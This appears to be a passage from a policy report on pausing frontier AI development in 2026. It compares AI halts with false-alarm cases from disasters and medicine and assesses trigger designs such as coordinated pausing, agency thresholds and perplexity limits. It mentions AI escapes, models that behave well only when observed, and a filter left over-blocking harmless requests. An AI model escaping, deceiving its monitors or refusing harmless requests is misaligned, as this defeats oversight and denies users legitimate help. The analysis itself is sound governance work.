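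Sceptics also argue from history. Sarah Guo, a venture investor, said at the same 2024 conference as Roose that "everything from trains to electricity" had once seemed like the end of the world. Some Victorian doctors did believe that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, but that is a much smaller fear than extinction. A closer parallel is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that he was wrong. AI researchers have no such agreement, as the survey of 1,580 shows, so the fact that earlier fears were wrong is little reason to dismiss this one.

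### Whether one halt made the next harder

Showing a cry-wolf effect would require finding people who took the early warnings seriously and later stopped. Ng comes nearest to claiming such an effect. He said that "this wave of PR has kicked up again", as though earlier warnings were a reason to discount the new ones. But in 2015 he was already comparing worries about evil AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars, so GPT-2 and the pause letter cannot have made him a sceptic.

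The companies' own behaviour shows no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Between July and September, OpenAI's halts widened from research runs with access to code or the internet to all training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its leaders ordered the September halt knowing how much the summer's delays had set back research, and they said afterwards that they expected to "hit pause" again. This resembles the forecasting experiment in which people who had been through missed alarms spent more on protection. These halts don't test the effect of false alarms, because each followed a real break-in, capability or escape.

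The suspension of Fable 5 is the only candidate for a false alarm, and its effects are hard to trace. The government ordered it in June and was rejecting a slowdown by September, but nothing Trump said linked that position to Fable 5. He gave competition with China as his reason, and he regards fears about AI as overblown in general.

Repeated polls could show whether halts change public support for slowing AI, if pollsters asked the same question before and after each halt. The results from September would still be hard to interpret, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay, the disclosures about government websites and OpenAI's halt all came within a few weeks, and any of them could have changed people's minds. News of a halt also usually comes with news of the incident that caused it, which pushes opinion the other way.

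Anthropic's delay is the best opportunity for such a poll, because there was no incident to frighten people. It will also test patience in a way the earlier halts did not, because the OpenAI halts with known lengths ended within two weeks and the company could point to something that had gone wrong. If Amodei extends the delay in January and nothing bad happens, Anthropic's new shareholders will have to decide how long to support a halt when nobody can show what it prevented.

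## What the cases share and what they imply for halt triggers

The older cases give some idea of who loses patience after a needless halt, though nobody knows how long Anthropic's shareholders will stay patient. The table compares those cases with the AI halts of 2026. In the last column, "threshold" means how much evidence the authority wanted before acting again, and "power" means what it could still order.

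| Case | Alarms or halts | Cost of each | Did the truth become known? | Who paid | What changed next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tornado warnings | Routine; about three in four false | Up to half an hour in shelter | Yes, almost at once | Households | Compliance: studies disagree. Threshold: apparently higher after 2011 |
| Hospital monitors | 187 audible alarms per bed per day in one study | Minutes of a nurse's time | Usually, at the bedside | Nurses, and patients whose emergencies staff missed | Compliance: slower in some studies. Threshold: some hospitals widened alarm limits |
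| South Carolina hurricanes, 1996–99 | Six near misses in one county | Up to about $775 a person, by a Gulf Coast estimate | Yes, within days | Residents | Compliance: 84% of a small group left for Floyd, the fifth storm. Threshold: no sign of a rise |
| Hurricane Rita, Houston, 2005 | One mass evacuation, much of it without an order | At least 60 deaths, perhaps 107 | Yes, within days | Residents | Threshold: higher for mass evacuations. Power: new zones allowed smaller ones |
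| La Soufrière, Guadeloupe, 1976 | One four-month evacuation | $342 million | Partly; scientists still disagree about the magma | Evacuees, among others | Compliance: trust reportedly fell, but nobody measured behaviour |
| Nevado del Ruiz, Colombia, 1985 | One missed alarm | About 23,000 deaths | Yes, the same night | Residents | Threshold: lower; a false alarm followed within days |
| European airspace, 2010 | One closure of about a week | $1.7 billion in airline revenue | Partly, after months of study | Airlines and passengers | Compliance: held in 2011. Power: blanket closures no longer the normal response |
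| Covid-19 vaccine pauses, 2021 | One in the US, one in each of many European countries | One to two weeks without one vaccine | Largely, within weeks | Manufacturers and people awaiting a dose | Compliance: no clear effect on uptake in Europe. Power: intact; many regulators later restricted the vaccines |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | One government order | 18 days without the product | Disputed | Anthropic and its users | Too early to tell |
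| OpenAI, July to October 2026 | Two to five halts, depending on the grouping | Delays and lost ground | Mostly yes | OpenAI | Threshold: no sign of a rise |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | One | At least six weeks | No specific danger to confirm | Anthropic | Not yet known |

The clearest signs of weaker compliance come from places such as intensive care, where alarms were frequent and each did little harm. After rare and expensive alarms, most people seem to have obeyed the next order, and the authorities changed their behavior more than the public did. Houston's officials became wary of mass evacuations, and aviation regulators rewrote their rules.

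It also matters who bears the losses. South Carolina's households each lost a few days and some money, and had no organisation to press for fewer evacuations. A small number of airlines lost heavily and got a new ash limit within a week. An AI developer is in a stronger position than the airlines, because in a voluntary halt it both bears the losses and makes the decision. The closest older case is Colombia, where the government would have had to answer for an expensive evacuation and did not order one in time.

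We cannot conclude much from counting the table's rows, because a needless halt that caused little trouble and was soon forgotten is unlikely to become a case study.

### From an internal flag to a government order

A major AI halt is rare, expensive and hard to verify, and the company that pays for it holds most of the evidence about whether it was needed. None of the older cases has all these features. The best comparison depends on who is halting work and how much of it they stop.

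An internal flag is most like a bedside monitor alarm, and alarm fatigue is the main worry.

Executives who halt a training run because of a specific finding are more like a governor with a hurricane offshore, who has to act before the evidence is complete. But a hurricane passes within days. If the danger may last for months and experts disagree about it throughout, the halt is closer to the evacuation of La Soufrière. Anthropic's delay resembles that evacuation, although the company had no equivalent of the volcano's earthquakes.

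Halting one product, such as Fable 5, is like pausing a vaccine, because most customers can use something else in the meantime. A government order for every developer to halt would be like the closure of European airspace, and developers would probably obey it, as Ryanair obeyed the closure.

Congress has considered giving the US government a power of this kind. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, includes an emergency shutdown authority, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Only one Commerce Department official could enforce the law, even if that official took no interest, and the states would have permanently lost the power to act themselves. This comes from a first reading of the bill, not a full analysis. If it is right, the law would be very vulnerable to the kind of reluctance Galveston County's officials have shown since Rita.

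### Whether an early halt spends support or builds it

One view is that an early halt uses up political support that will be needed later. Amodei (2026) comes close to this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them", and that a backlash was inevitable. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi agrees that the 2023 pause letter was a mistake, but adds that every important cause has had such overreach. Both were writing about calls for a halt. No developer had halted, so neither could cite a needless halt.

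The opposite view is that early halts make later ones easier. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that acting early sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to slow development competently. Karnofsky (2024) makes a related case for company safety commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that research alone could take decades to produce mature rules, so companies should try rough ones and correct them as problems appear. He accepts that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress.

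Amodei now holds a version of the second view as well. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic's "experience and rapid iteration" will show lawmakers how slowing down might work in practice. This is consistent with his earlier view because he thinks the evidence missing in 2023 now exists, so much of the dispute is about what counts as early.

The cases support the claim about practice fairly well. South Carolina planned for one-way traffic after the jams of Hurricane Floyd, and Houston drew up evacuation zones after Rita. Colombia had almost no such experience, and its plan for passing on warnings was still unfinished when the mud reached Armero. Anthropic says its delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, but that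 count is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the issues were.

However, Houston and South Carolina learned from evacuations that had gone badly. A drill might have exposed some of the same faults with much less harm, and it would not have been a false alarm, because everyone would have known it was a drill. AI Futures similarly recommends that the government and companies pilot restrictions before they need them.

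The evidence on political support is more mixed. The airspace closure lost support, but mainly among airlines, which already had strong reasons to oppose it. Among the American public, support for caution was high after the halts of 2026. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Four in five want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

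These figures do not show that halts do no harm to public support, since the incidents that prompted the halts may have frightened people more than the halts annoyed them. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how concern about rogue agents merged with existing anger about data centres in the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Public opinion also has limited influence for now. Wiblin notes that Trump could veto a bill, and that overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

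When no incident precedes a halt, critics can supply their own explanation for it. Hot Air reproduces a post claiming that Anthropic had missed its schedule and rebranded the delay as "heroic moral restraint". The post includes no evidence, but Anthropic cannot easily disprove the claim without publishing its internal plans.

Waiting also carries a political risk. AI policy writer Dean Ball says in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that he had long feared policymakers would ignore catastrophic risks until a vivid demonstration, then panic and regulate more harshly than necessary. Colombia's mistaken eruption alert, three days after the disaster, is a small example of overreaction after a missed alarm.

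An early halt also doesn't necessarily build the right institutions. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that US government interventions in AI are often half-reversed, but that "something usually sticks". After the Fable 5 order, a filter that blocks harmless requests more often stayed in place.

On balance, the claim about practice has better evidence, provided that somebody uses the halt to repair something. There is a real danger that the companies that pay for halts will stop supporting them, but the public shows little sign of doing so yet. A developer or government that wants to halt early would do well to keep the first halts short and tie them to evidence that outsiders can check.

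### Six design measures

Graded levels let an authority take a modest step on weak evidence and save a full stop for stronger evidence. They reduce missed alarms, because the first threshold can be low, and they make each false alarm less disruptive. Volcanic ash is the best example, since airlines cancelled far fewer flights under the graded rules of 2011 than during the closure of 2010, though the later ash cloud was also smaller. The danger is that each level adds a decision that somebody can put off. At Armero, officials told the town to prepare, but the order to leave never reached most people. A trigger might therefore move to the next level automatically unless a named person stops it.

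A second independent test before an expensive step reduces false alarms. In Guadeloupe, a laboratory outside the dispute found no fresh glass in ash from the first explosion. But a second test takes time and gives a dangerous system another chance to pass. In the earlier worked example, requiring two positive results cut the share of dangerous runs halted from 90% to 81%. A developer also has to agree beforehand on what makes a test valid, or the result may be disputed, as it was after Ryanair's flight over Scotland.

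Short halts that lapse unless someone renews them make false alarms less harmful, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. On the Vesuvius figures, a 10% chance of an eruption would justify a three-month evacuation, while about 1.5% would justify a two-week one, if the two weeks covered the dangerous period. The vaccine pauses also support short halts, since regulators learned a great deal within days. Colombia is a strong counterexample. If the government had evacuated Armero for a month after the September explosion and then let the order lapse, people would have been home when the mud came in November.

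Automatic expiry also answers the common objection that a halt could go on indefinitely. The economist Robin Hanson warns in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that restrictions could continue for as long as regulators express concern, because nobody is close to a major advance in controlling AI. An expiry date makes regulators produce fresh evidence to extend a halt, but they may find none if nobody understands the danger. The developer may then resume because the investigators ran out of time.

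Published restart conditions guard against resuming while the danger remains and against staying stopped after it has gone. Aviation regulators had no such conditions in April 2010, and had to choose an ash limit while the airlines' losses mounted. The vaccine pause is weaker support for publishing conditions, because the US agencies managed well without naming a number of cases in advance. Conditions written too early may test the wrong thing, and a developer may satisfy the wording without removing the danger. Anthropic's delay has a review date, but Amodei has so far said only that he must be satisfied with progress.

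Stating probabilities mainly prevents later missed alarms, because people are less likely to mistake a reasonable precaution for a blunder and ignore the next order. It does not improve the test itself. Students deciding whether to salt roads complied more when they saw the chance of ice. In Guadeloupe, the prefect's near-certainty of an eruption probably had the opposite effect. However, opponents can attack a published estimate, and some directors may take a 4% chance of catastrophe as permission to carry on.

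Finally, a public review after every halt can reduce both false and missed alarms, if it covers the alarms that leaders rejected as well as those they acted on. The Guadeloupe review was careful, but the experts did not meet until 2007, 31 years after the evacuation. AI reviews need to be faster because, according to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, alarming reports about AI agents soon attract "debunkings" that blame bad programming or poor security. A developer could publish a short factual account within weeks and a full review later.

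Reviews take skilled staff away from other work and may reveal security flaws or trade secrets. These concerns already limit outside scrutiny. In a response to Amodei's November essay, thezvi says evaluators working inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because of worries about intellectual property.

### Stopping every developer at once

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the fullest early design for an AI halt trigger. Under their proposal, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research. Other developers are told of the result and do the same. They all investigate,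 add safeguards and resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. Its attraction is that no developer gains by continuing while a competitor stops. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that fear of losing ground to competitors keeps each company from slowing down first, even when all of them think a slowdown would make AI safer. But Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust law as a major obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to stop work might break it.

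Coordination also multiplies false alarms. Bedside monitors have the same problem, but false alarms from AI halt triggers are much more expensive. Suppose five developers each test a safe model, each test has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent. Acting alone, each developer would halt 10% of the time. If any alarm stops all five, each halts 41% of the time.

Alaga and Schuett say the threshold should be very high because the halt is so intrusive, but also that it is crucial not to miss dangerous models. They don't say how to balance the two. Only a better test can reduce both false alarms and missed alarms, so their scheme particularly needs a second test and graded levels. For example, one alarm could place light restrictions on everybody, and a full halt could wait until an independent auditor confirms the alarm. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in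 which 93% thought developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, though agreement was probably that high partly because "sufficiently" leaves the threshold undefined.

### Thresholds set by an agency

Amodei's November plan would move this decision from companies to government. According to Hot Air's summary, he wants a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to set capability levels and the safety and security standards for each. The agency could block the training or use of a model that reached a level without meeting that level's standards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power.

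The plan resembles the current ash rules, under which an airline may fly in thick ash if a regulator has accepted its safety case. A developer would know beforehand what it had to do to continue, which Anthropic did not know when it received the Fable 5 order. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that under a separate principle on testing, officials would follow a clear procedure when blocking a model that poses an unacceptable risk. That might make people less likely to suspect political motives.

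Critics worry more about missed alarms. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at AI Futures, argue that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), they fear that companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". The biology trials and the disputed scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol strongly support this objection. Even if an agency set its levels perfectly, its test could still place a dangerous model below them.

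Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will push for it. He says the only federal bill the company's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would have let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. That threshold would make the trigger almost useless for slow or hidden dangers, such as the one in Colombia, which became imminent about two hours before the mud arrived.

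AI Futures has proposed an even more ambitious threshold, based on risk instead of capability. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. This would make the estimated probability explicit and reward companies for making their models safer, which a halt based on capability alone might not do.

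A 1% monthly risk is very high. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 40% in 17 months. AI Futures acknowledges that American aviation rules allow only a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but thinks that even 1% a month may be hard to achieve during very rapid progress. It also acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. The plan would take a weighted average of the assessors' estimates. Publishing the range as well would show how much they disagreed.

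### A limit on perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants a limit that companies can measure more directly. On 22 November, in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text or code. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

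log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. A score of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model is typically as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. The scores and capabilities below come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

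| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities expected, of unknown kind |

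Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The proposal's best feature is therefore that it includes a restart condition from the beginning. But he did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, as Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out.

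Perplexity has some advantages over a test of dangerous skills. Developers can measure it on a base model, before training teaches the model to carry out tasks, so a model that behaves well only under observation is less of a problem. Perplexity also changes gradually, which could help developers notice that a model is approaching a limit.

The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it misses what happens after pretraining. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from models that reason at length. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4 would probably have allowed GPT-5.2 too, although it was far more capable. The 2010 ash limit had a similar flaw, since it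 measured the concentration of ash but not how long an engine spent in it. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning adds capability without lowering perplexity, and he presumably wants the "other measurements" to fill the gap.

A perplexity limit could also cause false alarms, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A model that scores 0.69 might be very dangerous or merely better at mathematics. The limit would be a purely precautionary trigger, and the case for it depends on how far monitoring has fallen behind. OpenAI could make it less blunt by setting two limits, the first requiring further testing and the second requiring a halt.

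Developers would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity. OpenAI's scores come from samples of its own code, and companies divide text into tokens in different ways. But Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 base model on the same data, divided into tokens the same way, and reported a score of 0.819. Microsoft suggests that companies with different tokens could compare bits per byte, which measures prediction against the length of the text. An industry limit would also need test data that no developer had trained on, probably held by an outside body.

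### Waiting periods and limits on computing

Some of the 2026 proposals would slow development without any finding of danger. Amodei wants a law that prevents developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend. Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. Amodei would probably allow exceptions for safety and security work. The law is meant to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can study them.

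Since every sufficiently advanced model would have to wait, no model's wait could be a false alarm in the usual sense. That should protect the rule from the cry-wolf effect, just as drivers don't stop trusting a red light because no car crossed. The wait also leaves time for a second test without delaying anything else, since the company can sell the new model meanwhile and its researchers can keep working with older ones.

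But how much a fixed period helps depends on the work done during it. If poor tests miss a problem, the wait still ends on schedule. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposed periods were too short and that nothing in the plan would prevent progress from "dramatically accelerating". The agency would also have to decide which models are significantly more capable, and Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's discussion that nobody can measure the frontier.

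AI Futures suggests a much longer delay, in which companies could not use a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. Alternatively, companies might have to use 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Auditors could check those shares more objectively than they could judge whether a model is dangerous. But AI Futures concedes that the extra time would come mostly at fairly low levels of capability, when slowing down is least useful.

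The simplest option AI Futures proposes is a temporary halt to all improvements in frontier models, which the government could order with almost no preparation. AI Futures would generally start with this halt and adopt more precise rules as they became ready. Europe's aviation regulators also started with a broad halt in 2010, then accepted an ash limit before they understood it well. Piloting the precise rules before a halt, as AI Futures also recommends, would make the halt shorter and perhaps unnecessary.

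AI Futures is confident that strict limits should begin at about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about starting today, which some consider clearly beneficial and others neutral or only slightly good. The group also warns that AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one. A trigger that depends on such agreement would therefore need a deadline by which someone must decide without it.
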